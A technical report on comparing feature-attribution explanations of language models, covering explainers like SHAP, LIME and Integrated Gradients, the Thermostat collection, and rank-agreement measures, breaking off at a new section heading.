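# Comparing explanations of language models with shared benchmarks, stored collections and interactive tools

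## What is compared when explanation methods are compared

An explanation method, or explainer, is a procedure that produces an account of why a trained model gave a particular output. For language models, this account is usually a feature attribution, which gives each piece of the input text a number meant to show how much that piece contributed. Researchers have published dozens of explainers since the mid-2010s, and different explainers often give different results for the same text. To compare them, people use shared material such as annotated texts, files of ready-made explanations, scoring software and graphical tools.

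A single sentence is enough to show the problem. Attanasio, Pastor and colleagues (2022), in *ferret*, gave "Great movie for a great nap!" to a publicly available sentiment classifier. Most people would read the sentence as a joke at the film's expense. The classifier put 92% of its probability on Positive, 6% on Neutral and 1% on Negative. Several explainers then computed how much each word had contributed to the Positive score. Two of them, SHAP and LIME, gave these results:

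| Token | SHAP | LIME |
|---|---|---|
| Great | 0.35 | −0.07 |
| movie | 0.12 | −0.08 |
| for | 0.05 | 0.03 |
| a | 0.06 | −0.01 |
| great | 0.35 | −0.24 |
| nap | 0.00 | 0.17 |
| ! | 0.05 | 0.06 |

SHAP puts most of the weight on the two occurrences of "great" and none on "nap". LIME's highest score goes to "nap", and its strongest evidence against Positive is the second "great". Someone debugging the classifier with SHAP would conclude that the word "great" overrides its context. Someone using LIME would go looking for whatever in the training data made naps a sign of a good film. (In their running text Attanasio and colleagues describe the prediction as Negative, but the output they print has Positive far ahead, and the scores are for Positive.)

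The rows of the table are tokens, the words, parts of words and punctuation marks that software splits a text into before the model processes it. The model turns each token into a list of numbers, called an embedding, and uses many layers of arithmetic to compute a raw score, called a logit, for each class. The softmax formula converts the logits into probabilities that add up to 1, and the model predicts the class with the highest probability. Calculating back from the printed probabilities gives a logit for Positive about 4.2 higher than the logit for Negative and 2.7 higher than the logit for Neutral.

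An attribution explains only one of these numbers, which has to be chosen first. The score for "nap" with respect to Positive is separate from its score with respect to Negative. The choice between logit and probability also matters. For this sentence, adding 1 to the Positive logit would raise the probability by about 0.05, while subtracting 1 would lower it by about 0.11. For a model that writes text, the usual target is the score of the next token, and the rest of the arithmetic is the same.

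### How the explainers compute their scores

The model already computes attention weights to make its prediction, so using them as an explanation takes no extra computation. In a transformer, the network design behind nearly all current language models, each layer rebuilds the vector for every token as a weighted mixture of the vectors at all positions, and people read a heavily weighted token as an important one. But after the first layer, the vector at the position of "nap" already contains information from the rest of the sentence, so a weight on that position is not a weight on that word alone. DeYoung, Jain and colleagues (2019), in *ERASER*, give this mixing as the likely reason attention weights do not in general explain predictions well. Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, repeat a second objection from earlier critiques, that quite different attention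 weights can produce nearly the same prediction.

Gradient times input multiplies each input number by the gradient, the rate at which the output changes when that number changes slightly. For a linear model this is the product of coefficient and value, which is why Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, call it a reasonable starting point. The method fails where the function is flat. Their example is f(x) = 1 − ReLU(1 − x), where ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. This function rises from 0 at x = 0 to 1 at x = 1 and then stays at 1. At x = 2 the gradient is zero, so the method gives x no credit for the output, even though x is the only input.

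In text, each token is a vector of hundreds of numbers, so gradient times input gives hundreds of products per token, which someone must combine into one score. Atanasova, Simonsen and colleagues (2020), in *A Diagnostic Study of Explainability Techniques for Text Classification*, tried the two common ways, the average and the length of the vector (its L2 norm), and ran each explainer through five tests of quality. For a transformer on one dataset of sentence pairs, gradient times input had a mean score of 0.796 with the length and 0.364 with the average. These scores ranked second and last among nine explainer variants, although both came from the same gradients. They guess that averaging smooths the differences away.

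Integrated Gradients is the repair that Sundararajan and colleagues proposed for the flat regions. It needs a baseline x′, an input that stands for the absence of information; for text they suggest embeddings of all zeros. The method moves in a straight line from the baseline to the real input x, averages the gradient along the way and multiplies by the distance covered:

IGᵢ = (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) × ∫₀¹ ∂f(x′ + α(x − x′)) / ∂xᵢ dα

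In the flat example, with a baseline of 0, the gradient is 1 for the first half of the path and 0 for the second. The average gradient, ½, times the distance, 2, gives 1, which is the whole change in the output. The scores always add up to f(x) − f(x′), a property that Sundararajan and colleagues call completeness.

Occlusion is the simplest of these methods. It replaces one token with a blank, runs the model again and records the change in the output. It tests each word only with all the others in place, so if two words give the model the same information, as the two occurrences of "great" may here, removing either one can change very little.

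*Why Should I Trust You?* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2016) describes LIME (Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations), which makes copies of a text with random sets of words missing and runs the model on each copy. It then fits a linear model that predicts the outputs from which words are present, and each word's coefficient is its attribution. The fit gives more weight to copies that resemble the original, so the attributions depend on the measure of resemblance and the number of copies.

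Shapley value sampling applies a rule from game theory for dividing a joint payoff among players. It adds the words to an empty text one at a time in random order, records how much each addition changes the output, and averages each word's effect over many such orders. It relies on sampling because the exact answer requires every subset of the words, which is 2^d subsets for d tokens. The sentence pairs that Atanasova and colleagues used average 27 tokens, and a text of that length has about 134 million subsets. A model cannot process a gap in its input, so something must replace the words not yet added. Sarpong and Commey say that how these absent words are represented is often the most consequential choice in the calculation.

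SHAP (SHapley Additive exPlanations) is a family of methods for estimating Shapley values more cheaply. Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, introduced it, and their general-purpose version, Kernel SHAP, is LIME's regression with a different weighting. They proved that one particular weighting makes the coefficients equal to the Shapley values. For seven tokens, it gives a copy with a single surviving token the same weight as a copy with a single token missing, and ten times the weight of a copy with three or four left. LIME gives the nearly empty copies the least weight of all. (The SHAP column in the table comes from a further variant, Partition SHAP.)

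What a user can run depends on access and budget:

| Explainer | Access to the model | Runs of the model for d tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Attention weights | internal weights | 1 |
| Gradient times input | gradients | 1, with one backward pass |
| Integrated Gradients | gradients | 20 to 300, each with a backward pass |
| Occlusion | outputs only | d + 1 |
| LIME | outputs only | one per copy, often thousands |
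| Shapley value sampling | outputs only | about d per random order |
| Kernel SHAP | outputs only | one per sampled subset; fewer than Shapley value sampling for similar accuracy |

A company that sells a model over the internet usually keeps the weights private, so its customers can't use attention or either gradient method. They can use methods that need only the model's outputs, but these take longer to run. Ribeiro and colleagues needed under three seconds on a laptop to explain a random forest's prediction using 5,000 altered copies of the input, but around ten minutes per prediction for a large image network. Atanasova and colleagues also found LIME, occlusion and Shapley value sampling considerably slower than the gradient methods.

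### Different answers without an error

Two explanation methods can disagree about a model without either being wrong about it. Sundararajan and colleagues give the example of a function that returns the smaller of two inputs, with x₁ = 1, x₂ = 3 and a baseline of zero for both. Integrated Gradients gives all the credit to x₁, because x₁ is the smaller input at every point on the straight line from the baseline, so only changes in x₁ affect the output. The Shapley value gives each input ½, because the output stays at zero until both inputs have changed from the baseline, and each input is the second to change in one of the two possible orders. Both calculations are correct, and the researchers, who were arguing for their own method, concede that preferring one result is "somewhat subjective".

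A single method can also give conflicting explanations when its settings change. Sarpong and Commey apply Integrated Gradients to the product x₁x₂ at the point (1, 1). The credit splits evenly between x₁ and x₂ with the baseline (0, 0), but all of it goes to x₂ with the baseline (1, 0). They conclude that people can learn about the model from a disagreement only to the extent that the two methods share their baseline, their notion of a missing word and their other settings. This seems right, but it doesn't much help the person with the nap sentence, who wants to know whether to worry about "great" or "nap" and has two explainers that are both meant to answer that question.

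People who use explainers at work often find that they disagree. For *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022) interviewed 25 data scientists at American technology and finance companies. Of these, 22 almost always ran several explainers on the same prediction, and 21 had run into disagreements. Twenty-four thought the raw numbers from different methods were not comparable. They were bothered instead by differences in the top features, their order or their signs. The explanations of the nap sentence differ in all three ways. In a separate online study with 24 data scientists, 86% of responses were from people who settled such conflicts by an arbitrary rule, such as choosing a favourite method, or did not know how to settle them.

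### Faithfulness and plausibility

A rule for choosing between explanation methods would need some idea of what a good explanation is. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, argued that researchers had been confusing faithfulness with plausibility. Faithfulness is how accurately an explanation reflects what the model did to reach its output. Plausibility is how convincing the explanation is to people, which in practice usually means how well it matches the reasons they would have given.

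An explanation can be plausible without being faithful to the model's reasoning. Jacovi and Goldberg give the example of a second network that learns from human-written explanations and then produces a fluent reason for each of the model's decisions, though nothing ties that reason to how the model decided. They also imagine a heat map that highlights random content words when the model is right and random punctuation when it is wrong. Users would make better decisions because they would trust the nicer-looking maps, but none of the maps would show how the model reached its prediction. The danger is clearest in their example of a judge who sees a prediction that a defendant will reoffend, along with a convincing explanation, and takes the explanation for the model's actual reasoning.

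Ribeiro and colleagues give an example of the reverse case. Their classifier sorted newsgroup messages into Christianity and atheism with 94% accuracy on held-out messages. LIME attributed its predictions to words such as "Posting", "Host" and "Re", which come from message headers and have nothing to do with religion, so a person would not give them as reasons. But "Posting" occurred in 22% of the training messages, and 99% of those were in the atheism class, so a classifier that used it would have done very well in training. These counts do not depend on LIME, so they are evidence that its odd explanation is faithful.

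Asking people whether an explanation looks right therefore cannot measure its faithfulness. As Jacovi and Goldberg remark, people who knew how the model worked would not need the explanation. Suppose annotators mark "nap" as the word that reveals the joke. An explainer that ranks "nap" highest then matches their annotation whether or not the classifier used the word. LIME would match here even though it presents "nap" as evidence for Positive.

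Measuring faithfulness without people is hard in a different way. The obvious test is to delete the highlighted words and see whether the output changes. Jacovi and Goldberg point out that such tests assume that the parts of an input contribute independently, which is not true of a function that returns the smaller of two inputs. Sundararajan and colleagues had already decided against empirical tests of their own method because, when a score was bad, they could not tell whether the altered input, the model or the explainer was at fault. They argued from mathematical properties instead. Jacovi and Goldberg recommended asking how faithful a method is for a given model, task or kind of input, rather than whether it is faithful or not.

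Palikhe, Wang and colleagues (2025) still use this pair of terms in *Towards Transparent AI* to organise the evaluation of explanations for language models. They expect the tension between the two to be worse in these models than in simpler ones.

### Four kinds of shared resource

Around 2020, many studies had evaluated explainers, but readers could not combine the results to decide which explainer to trust. DeYoung and colleagues complained that each line of work had its own datasets and metrics. Jacovi and Goldberg found that tests of faithfulness were often unique to one paper and inconsistent with those in other papers. According to Atanasova and colleagues, a proper comparison has to vary the type of explainer, the task and the model architecture, but existing studies usually varied at most two of these. Readers could not go back to the raw attributions either. *THERMOSTAT* (Feldhus,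 Schwarzenberg and Möller, 2021) cited some two dozen papers that had produced or used attributions, and none of them linked to the attributions themselves.

The remedy was modeled on GLUE, a shared set of language-understanding tests that DeYoung and colleagues credit with driving rapid progress. The analogy is imperfect because there is no answer key for explanations, as there is for GLUE questions. DeYoung and colleagues recognized this, and they called their public ranking a "results board" and declined to put any one metric above the others.

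Four kinds of resource came out of this period. Human-annotated benchmarks, of which ERASER is the best known, contain texts on which people have marked the evidence for the right answer. Stored collections contain precomputed explanations; Thermostat has more than 200,000. Scoring libraries such as ferret let a user run several explainers on a chosen model and get a score for each. Interactive interfaces let a person view explanations, change the text and see the effect. Of these interfaces, Feldhus and colleagues considered the Language Interpretability Tool, which Tenney and colleagues released in 2020, the closest to their own work.

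All four save labour and make results easier to compare by settling some choices in advance, such as which texts to use, which class to explain, what replaces a missing word, how many copies LIME makes, and how hundreds of numbers are reduced to one. In Atanasova and colleagues' study, a single such choice moved gradient times input from second place to last. When a choice like this is the default in a popular library, it affects everyone who leaves it unchanged, rather than just one paper. The rest of this report examines how far shared data, defaults and scores determine what counts as a good explanation when many people use them.

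## Using stored explanations or computing new ones

Anyone who compares explainers can run them or load stored scores from a collection such as Thermostat. Feldhus and two colleagues at the German Research Center for Artificial Intelligence released Thermostat in 2021 for text classifiers. They used more than 10,000 GPU hours to build it, which is over a year on one graphics processor, and ran up to 24 processors at a time.

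The collection covers five transformer architectures (ALBERT, BERT, ELECTRA, RoBERTa and XLNet). At its release it had five explainers: Integrated Gradients, LIME, occlusion, Shapley value sampling and a version of gradient times input. The texts come from four datasets that are popular in language research. On the project's page, Feldhus, Schwarzenberg and Möller list the contents of each:

| Dataset | What the classifier decides | Texts | Models |
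|---|---|---|---|
| IMDb | whether a film review is positive or negative | 25,000 | 5 |
| MultiNLI | whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither | 9,815 | 5 |
| XNLI (English part) | the same as MultiNLI | 5,010 | 5 |
| AG News | the topic of a news story | 7,600 | 3 |

Applying five explainers to these 18 pairs of dataset and model gives 90 configurations, and 86 were available at release. Feldhus and colleagues report over 200,000 explanations, but they seem to be counting model decisions, because multiplying texts by models gives about 222,000. Each explainer produces one list of scores per decision, so the full 90 configurations would hold about 1.1 million lists. On average, a list took at least half a minute of GPU time.

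### What a record contains

A user loads one configuration with two lines of code and an identifier such as "imdb-bert-lig". The identifier's three parts name the dataset, the model and the explainer, here Layer Integrated Gradients. Changing the last part to "lime" loads LIME's scores for the same reviews and model.

Every record has five fields: the text's number in the dataset, its token IDs, one attribution score per token, the true label and the model's logits. One example on the project's page is a film review that begins "amazing movie. some of the script writing could have been better". Integrated Gradients gives "amazing" a score of 2.31, "movie" 0.07, "writing" −0.40 and "better" −0.41. The record doesn't state which class these scores explain. Feldhus and colleagues always explained the class with the highest logit, so the user has to work it out from the logits. If that is the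 positive class here, the scores make sense, because "amazing" counts towards it and the complaint about the script counts against it.

A user cannot check these numbers from the record alone. Integrated Gradients' scores should add up to the difference between the model's output for the review and its output for the baseline, but the record doesn't include the baseline's output. The lists can also end in padding, which is filler tokens added to bring short texts up to a standard length. The code ferret uses to load Thermostat removes the padding, and anyone who ranks the raw scores should do the same.

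Each version of the data comes with a configuration file that contains the settings. Integrated Gradients uses 25 steps, LIME uses 25 altered copies of each text and masks words with a probability of 0.3, and Shapley value sampling uses 25 random orders. Occlusion uses a sliding window that blanks out three neighbouring tokens at a time, so a word's score depends partly on the words next to it. Feldhus and colleagues planned to upload a new version if they found a bug or a better setting. Readers can therefore look up every setting if a study gives the identifier and the version.

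### Finding texts on which two models disagree

Feldhus and colleagues demonstrate the collection by looking for MultiNLI items on which BERT and ELECTRA disagree. They load the occlusion scores for both models, keep the items with different predictions, and pick one that they describe as short and interesting. ELECTRA correctly predicted contradiction for this item, while BERT predicted entailment, meaning that one sentence follows from the other. BERT's heat map gives little weight to the phrase "can be lost in an instant", and ELECTRA's gives it much more. They find this plausible because the phrase signals a contradiction and BERT got the item wrong.

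The search takes a few lines of code and no GPU, and it is a good way to find cases that deserve a closer look. But the comparison explains BERT's mistake less well than it seems to, because BERT's heat map is for the entailment logit and ELECTRA's is for the contradiction logit. There is no reason to expect a phrase that signals contradiction to raise the entailment logit, so it could get a low score in BERT's heat map even if it raised BERT's contradiction logit a good deal. To find out whether BERT overlooked the phrase, someone would have to run the model to get its occlusion scores for contradiction, which Thermostat doesn't have.

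### What storage saves

Feldhus and colleagues argued that a central store of explanations would make research easier to compare and replicate, save people from repeating the same computations, and let people without the hardware or expertise take part.

The amount of computation saved by reusing stored explanations depends on the explainer. In *Efficient Shapley Values Estimation by Amortization for Text Classification*, Yang, Yin and colleagues (2023) took all 9,815 of their reference explanations for MultiNLI, produced by Shapley value sampling, from Thermostat. They timed the same setting at 128 seconds per item on an A100, a powerful data-centre GPU, so computing the whole set at that speed would have taken about 350 hours. Thermostat had no explanations for Yelp restaurant reviews, so they computed 25,000 themselves. At the 184 seconds each that they measured, that is nearly 1,300 hours.

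Storing explanations saves much less time for gradient methods, even with larger models. *Faithfulness Evaluation for Decoder-only LLM Attributions with Controlled Retained Information* (2026) gives times per IMDb review for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, an eight-billion-parameter generative model. Gradient times input took 0.63 seconds, Integrated Gradients took 6.45, and Value Zeroing, which silences tokens one at a time inside the model, took 45.2. All 25,000 test reviews would take about four hours with gradient times input, 45 hours with Integrated Gradients and 314 hours with Value Zeroing. Few comparisons need all of them, and a sample of 500 would take between five minutes and a little over six hours, depending on the method.

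The argument from expertise was reasonable in 2021. Software such as Captum, the library that Feldhus and colleagues used, already implemented the explainers, but users still had to choose the settings and find a GPU. The argument from replicability holds for any analysis of the stored scores. Two groups that start from the same version have identical scores, so the explainers' settings can't be the reason they reach different conclusions. But they also share any mistakes in those scores, and Feldhus and colleagues offer "no warranties for the correctness of the heatmaps".

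### The choices a user inherits

Feldhus and colleagues computed Thermostat's explanations on test splits (a validation split for MultiNLI) because they expected texts that a model had not seen in training to be more informative. Researchers cannot use the collection to study how a model treats its training examples, or how the scores change when a word in a review changes. Yang and colleagues wanted explanations for new texts, so they trained a network to predict the scores directly, in under 50 milliseconds per text. The Spearman correlation between the predictions and the reference scores (1 means the same ranking and 0 means no relation) was 0.61 on Yelp and 0.42 on MultiNLI, where they had only Thermostat's 9,815 items.

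If a collection stores scores only for the predicted class, users can't use them to find out why a model rejected another class. This matters most for errors, as in the BERT example, where users would naturally want to know how the model used the evidence for the right answer. MultiNLI has three classes, so the collection lacks two thirds of the possible attributions for each decision.

Other people trained the classifiers and put them online, so a user can download the same classifier and compute whatever is missing, as long as its owner keeps it available. But the owners did not coordinate. For IMDb, "ELECTRA" is a small version from one contributor, and for MultiNLI it is a larger version from another. BERT's MultiNLI classifier comes from a third source. If BERT's and ELECTRA's explanations differ, a user can't tell from the collection whether the architecture or the training is responsible,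 or how much explanations vary between training runs of one architecture, because there is only one copy of each architecture per dataset. The four datasets also offer less variety than their number suggests, because XNLI has the same task and the same five classifiers as MultiNLI.

Each version of the data also stores only one run of each explainer, at one setting, so the user cannot see how much the scores would change in another run. Yang and colleagues measured this variation for Shapley value sampling by rerunning it on 500 MultiNLI items with 25 random orders per item, changing only the random seed. The rankings from different runs had an average correlation of 0.75 and shared an average of 3.54 of their top five tokens. Anyone who bases an argument on the top five tokens of a stored explanation can expect one or two of them to change in a rerun.

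The LIME scores are probably worse. A regression on 25 altered copies cannot determine the coefficients of more than 25 words, because infinitely many sets of coefficients fit the outputs equally well. Most film reviews are far longer than 25 words. Ribeiro and colleagues used 5,000 copies when they timed LIME. Yang and colleagues did not test LIME, but they tested its close relative Kernel SHAP. With 25 copies per item on MultiNLI, two runs had a correlation of 0.06 and shared on average less than one of their top five tokens. Thermostat has also had some files named "lime-100", presumably with 100 copies, but ferret's loading code skips them and loads the standard ones.

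Feldhus and colleagues deliberately limited their work to classification. They considered explaining other tasks, such as machine translation, an open problem and kept to what they called "well-trodden paths". Users therefore cannot use the work to find out why a model wrote a particular word, which is the usual question about language models in 2026.

### Upkeep since 2021

Thermostat grew for a while, adding two explainers, DeepLiftShap and GradientShap, which are both faster relatives of SHAP. In November 2025, the project's page listed seven explainers, which together filled 120 of 126 configurations. Feldhus and colleagues had invited others to add models and datasets, but the page still listed only the original four datasets and five architectures. Other researchers, including Yang and colleagues, used the data, and Attanasio and colleagues built access to the news and sentiment files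 into ferret.

Thermostat's data has become harder to load. Its load command calls the datasets library of Hugging Face, a company that hosts models and data, and relies on a script that tells the library how to read the files. In 2025, version 4.0 of the library dropped support for such scripts. In *Cannot load Conll2003*, a thread on Hugging Face's forum, a user who got the resulting error with another dataset is advised to install version 3.6.0 or earlier. This should also work for Thermostat if the links to its score files are still live. Having to know this undermines the promise of easy access for people without technical expertise.

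Thermostat shows few signs of maintenance. In November 2025, the newest version of its software on PyPI, where it is listed as *thermostat datasets*, was 1.1.0. That version was uploaded with Python 3.8, which stopped receiving security fixes in 2024. A web demo for browsing the heat maps opened in October 2021. By December 2024, its page showed a runtime error, and Feldhus and colleagues had not changed its code in about three years. The demo showed the same error on Hugging Face in May 2026. Thermostat now looks like an archive, though a patient user can probably still open it with older software.

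### Stored explanations for generative models

No collection of Thermostat's size and variety seems to exist for models that write text. The nearest is Inseq's *divemt_attributions* (2023), from the developers of a toolkit for explaining text generation. It has attributions for between 1,000 and 10,000 translations in six languages. It has had few users. In June 2024, Hugging Face's *Dataset Card for DivEMT Attributions* showed one download in the previous month and a preview that failed to load. Larger public collections describe features of a model's internal activations rather than scoring the words of an input.

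The amount of data is one obstacle to storing explanations. A classifier makes one decision per text, so one list of scores explains it. A generative model makes a new prediction for every token it writes. The method in *Explaining the Reasoning of Large Language Models Using Attribution Graphs* (2025) attributes each of these tokens to all the tokens before it, which gives a matrix of scores. For a prompt of 500 tokens and an answer of 300, the matrix has about 195,000 scores, compared with 500 for a classifier given the same prompt. The paper averages the scores over pairs of sentences, which makes the matrix much smaller but loses the detail about individual words. The matrix also explains only one answer, so the stored scores no longer apply if the model answers the same prompt differently the next time.

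### When stored explanations are enough

Stored explanations suffice when the question is about the explanations themselves and the collection already has the right texts, model, class and settings. For example, in *Saliency Map Verbalization*, Feldhus, Hennig and colleagues (2022) compared ways of putting heat maps into words and tested them on ten people, using Thermostat's Integrated Gradients scores for IMDb and AG News unchanged. They wanted to know whether the sentences matched the heat maps and helped readers, so it mattered little whether the heat maps were faithful to BERT.

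By contrast, *Integrating attention into explanation frameworks for language and vision transformers* (2025) needed new explanations, although it used BERT classifiers that are also in Thermostat, on the same two datasets. It studied explainers that use attention, and Thermostat has none. It computed scores from 100 sampled subsets of words per text.

Before using stored scores from an explainer that relies on random sampling, the user should also rerun it on about 100 of the texts with a new random seed. This would take about three and a half hours for Shapley value sampling on MultiNLI, at the speed Yang and colleagues measured. If the two runs differ as much as the explainers being compared differ from each other, the stored scores are too noisy for that comparison, and the user has to compute new ones with more samples.

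## Measuring how far methods agree

A user needs a measure of how much two explainers' explanations agree to judge whether they differ by more than sampling noise. The raw scores aren't comparable because LIME's are regression coefficients, while Integrated Gradients assigns each token a share of a change in the output. Most studies therefore compare how the explainers rank the tokens.

Kendall's tau compares two whole rankings. For every pair of tokens, one checks whether both explanations put the two in the same order. If C pairs are in the same order, D pairs are in opposite orders and no scores are tied, then

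τ = (C − D) / (C + D)

Identical rankings give 1, reversed rankings give −1, and unrelated rankings give about 0. A tau of 0.5 means three quarters of the pairs are in the same order.

The sentence "Great movie for a great nap!" has seven tokens and so 21 pairs. SHAP gives equal scores to the two occurrences of "great", and to "for" and the exclamation mark, so two pairs are tied. SHAP and LIME put only one of the other 19 pairs in the same order ("Great" above "movie") and the remaining 18 in opposite orders. The usual correction for ties divides by √(19 × 21), so tau is −17/19.97, or −0.85, which means the two rankings are almost opposite.

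This calculation ranks the tokens from the strongest evidence for Positive to the strongest evidence against it. Ignoring the signs and ranking by the size of the scores moves the second "great" from the bottom of LIME's ranking to the top. With that ranking, 11 pairs are in the same order and 8 are not, and tau is 0.15.

Top-k agreement considers only the k highest-ranked tokens in each explanation and gives the share that the two lists have in common. It depends on the signs as well:

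| SHAP and LIME on the nap sentence | Signs kept | Size only |
|---|---|---|
| Kendall's tau | −0.85 | 0.15 |
| Top-3 agreement | 0 of 3 | 2 of 3 |

Both columns are valid. Someone looking for evidence in favour of Positive needs the signs, but someone who only wants to know which words mattered may not. A published agreement score means little unless the reader knows whether the researchers kept the signs.

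### Low correlations on a transformer

In 2019, Jain and Wallace argued that attention weights are not explanations, partly because the weights correlated weakly with gradient times input and with occlusion. Other researchers then cited higher correlation with established explainers as evidence that they had improved attention. Neely, Schouten and colleagues asked in *Order in the Court* (2021) whether the established explainers agree with each other, and extended the work in *A Song of (Dis)agreement* (2022).

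They compared attention with LIME, Integrated Gradients, DeepLIFT (which compares the activations inside the network with those for a reference input) and two versions of SHAP. Grad-SHAP builds on Integrated Gradients, and Deep-SHAP builds on DeepLIFT. They trained two kinds of classifier three times each on five datasets. One was DistilBERT, a small transformer, and the other was a BiLSTM, an older type of network that reads a text word by word in both directions. For each trained model they explained 500 test texts, computed tau for every text and averaged the results:

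| Pair of methods | DistilBERT, IMDb | DistilBERT, MultiNLI | BiLSTM, IMDb | BiLSTM, MultiNLI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LIME and Integrated Gradients | 0.1050 | 0.1794 | 0.6538 | 0.3281 |
| Integrated Gradients and Grad-SHAP | 0.5495 | 0.4780 | 0.9409 | 0.8138 |
| DeepLIFT and Deep-SHAP | 0.4830 | 0.4985 | 0.8593 | 0.6208 |
| Grad-SHAP and Deep-SHAP | 0.1093 | 0.1752 | 0.7021 | 0.4015 |
| Attention and LIME | 0.1259 | 0.2678 | 0.2014 | 0.1958 |

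On DistilBERT, LIME and Integrated Gradients rank about 55% of the token pairs in a film review in the same order, compared with 50% by chance. For Integrated Gradients and Grad-SHAP, the figure is about 77%. Attention agrees weakly with the other methods, but on this model so do the methods that Jain and Wallace's argument would use as the standard. Neely and colleagues concluded that researchers should stop using rank correlation to evaluate attention.

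A low tau can understate how well two explainers agree on the important tokens, because all pairs count equally and most tokens in a long text hardly matter. Suppose two explainers agree on the ten most important tokens of a 200-token review, including their order, but rank the other 190 independently. Only 1,945 of the 19,900 pairs include a top-ten token, so tau would be about 0.10, close to the figure for LIME and Integrated Gradients on IMDb. Two explainers that agreed very slightly on every token could get the same tau. Neely and colleagues show a sentence with an average tau of 0.01, even though the heat maps look roughly alike and nearly all highlight the word "technically".

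### A partial replication with Thermostat

Feldhus and colleagues repeated the comparison of LIME and Integrated Gradients with Thermostat's stored scores, as a demonstration of how little code it takes. They got 0.0257 for IMDb and 0.1033 for MultiNLI. Both values are well below the originals, but MultiNLI is again the higher of the two, and they considered the findings reproduced "to a reasonable degree". The two studies differ in more ways than the model:

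| | Neely and colleagues | Feldhus and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Model | DistilBERT, three training runs | BERT, one training run |
| IMDb texts | 500 per run, none above 240 tokens | all 25,000 test reviews |
| MultiNLI texts | 500 per run, from XNLI's English test set | all 9,815 items of a validation split |
| Altered copies per text for LIME | 1,000 | 25 |
| Calculation | tau for each text, then the mean | one tau for all texts together |

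Feldhus and colleagues mention the different models and sample sizes in a footnote. The last difference is visible only in their code, which flattens the scores for all texts into one list per explainer before computing tau.

An example with invented scores shows what pooling can do. Each text has two tokens:

| | LIME | Integrated Gradients |
|---|---|---|
| Text 1, first token | 0.1 | 3 |
| Text 1, second token | 0.2 | 4 |
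| Text 2, first token | 0.3 | 1 |
| Text 2, second token | 0.4 | 2 |

Both explainers rank the second token higher in each text, so tau is 1 for each text and the mean is 1. Of the six pairs in the pooled list, the explainers put the two within-text pairs in the same order. They put the four cross-text pairs in opposite orders because LIME's scores are higher in text 2 and Integrated Gradients' are higher in text 1. The pooled tau is (2 − 4)/6, or −0.33.

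In a large dataset, nearly all the pairs combine tokens from different reviews. If the 25,000 reviews were all the same length, only about one pair in 25,000 would come from the same review. The pooled figure therefore mostly measures whether tokens that LIME scores higher than those in other reviews also score higher under Integrated Gradients, which is a reasonable question but not the one Neely and colleagues asked.

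Pooling doesn't explain the whole gap. LIME with 25 copies of a long review produces very noisy scores, and noise pulls tau towards 0 however one calculates it. The published numbers don't show how much each difference contributes. Anyone who can still open Thermostat's files could isolate the effect of pooling by computing tau for each text, which needs no GPU.

The part of the result that did replicate, higher agreement between LIME and Integrated Gradients on MultiNLI than on IMDb, does not hold for every model. On the BiLSTM, their agreement is 0.65 on IMDb and 0.33 on MultiNLI.

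### What practitioners count as disagreement

Tau gives the 150th token in a review the same weight as the first, but the data scientists whom Krishna and colleagues interviewed typically looked at the top five to ten features. Twenty-one of the 25 considered two explanations to disagree if their top features differed, 19 if the signs differed and 18 if the order did.

Krishna and colleagues turned these answers into measures. Feature agreement is top-k agreement with features ranked by the size of their scores, ignoring sign. Sign agreement counts only the shared features that have the same sign in both explanations, and rank agreement counts only those in the same position. In the nap sentence, SHAP and LIME both have "great" and "movie" in their top three but give each word opposite signs, so feature agreement is ⅔ and sign agreement is 0.

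They applied the measures to six explainers on an LSTM that sorted AG News stories by topic, with k = 11, a quarter of the average text length. Rank agreement was below 0.1 for most pairs of explainers. This measure is strict, since one extra word at the top of a list moves every other word out of position. Random rankings of 44 tokens would score about 0.02. Feature agreement was higher and reached 0.61 for the plain gradient and gradient times input, but two random choices of 11 tokens out of 44 would share a quarter of them on average.

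Their online study used a model that predicts whether a criminal defendant is at high risk of reoffending from seven features, such as age and number of earlier crimes. According to their appendix, they chose the defendant for whom the two feature rankings correlated best for each pair of explainers. Even so, participants judged in 68% of responses that the explanations mostly or completely disagreed. When participants had to choose which explanation to rely on, they picked Kernel SHAP in 67% of the disagreements that involved it and gradient times input in 7%. About a third of their reasons concerned a method's theory or how recent its paper was, and another third were that the explanation fitted their intuition, which is a judgment of plausibility.

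The widely repeated figure of 86% from this study is based on only 14 participants, those who said they met such disagreements in their own work. It combines the seven who had personal rules for choosing a method and the five who had no way to decide. The other two said they would use a measure of faithfulness.

### Choosing how many tokens to compare

Top-k agreement depends on k, and it reaches 1 for any two explainers when k equals the length of the text. Short texts can therefore make a new procedure look better than it is. Aswani and Shetty (2024), in *Explainable News Summarization*, split news articles into segments with related content, explained each segment separately and found that four explainers disagreed much less than on whole articles. Some of this reduction would occur even with random explanations, because two random choices of three sentences overlap by 15% on average in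 a 20-sentence article and by 60% in a five-sentence segment.

Kamp, Beinborn and Fokkens (2023) choose k separately for each explanation by selecting its peaks, which are tokens that score higher than both neighbours and above the average for the text (*Dynamic Top-k Estimation Consolidates Disagreement between Feature Attribution Methods*). In LIME's explanation of the nap sentence, the peaks are "nap" (0.17) and "for" (0.03). The exclamation mark scores 0.06 but isn't a peak, because its neighbour "nap" scores higher. The idea is that a high score often belongs to a phrase, and one token is enough to represent it.

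They tested this with six explainers on a DistilBERT model for sentence pairs that averaged 21 tokens. To measure agreement, they took every token that at least one explainer had selected, calculated the share of explainers that had selected it, and averaged these shares. For two explainers with the same k, this measure can't fall below 0.5. On the nap sentence with k = 3, SHAP and LIME share two of their top three tokens. Their agreement is 0.75 by this measure and 0.5 by the Jaccard index, which divides the number of tokens both selected by the number at least one selected.

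The peaks mainly helped the two explainers that had agreed least with the rest. Compared with a fixed k of 1, agreement rose by 0.10 for gradient times input and 0.01 for Integrated Gradients. Compared with k = 4, it rose by 0.02 and 0.01, and there was no gain above k = 5. Integrated Gradients had an average of 7.3 peaks per text, so part of the gain over a small fixed k may come from selecting more tokens. People had marked about four tokens per item in this dataset, and a fixed k of 4 or 5 does nearly as well as the peaks. Peaks are more useful when nobody has marked the texts and there is no other basis for choosing k.

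### Preferences for certain words and positions

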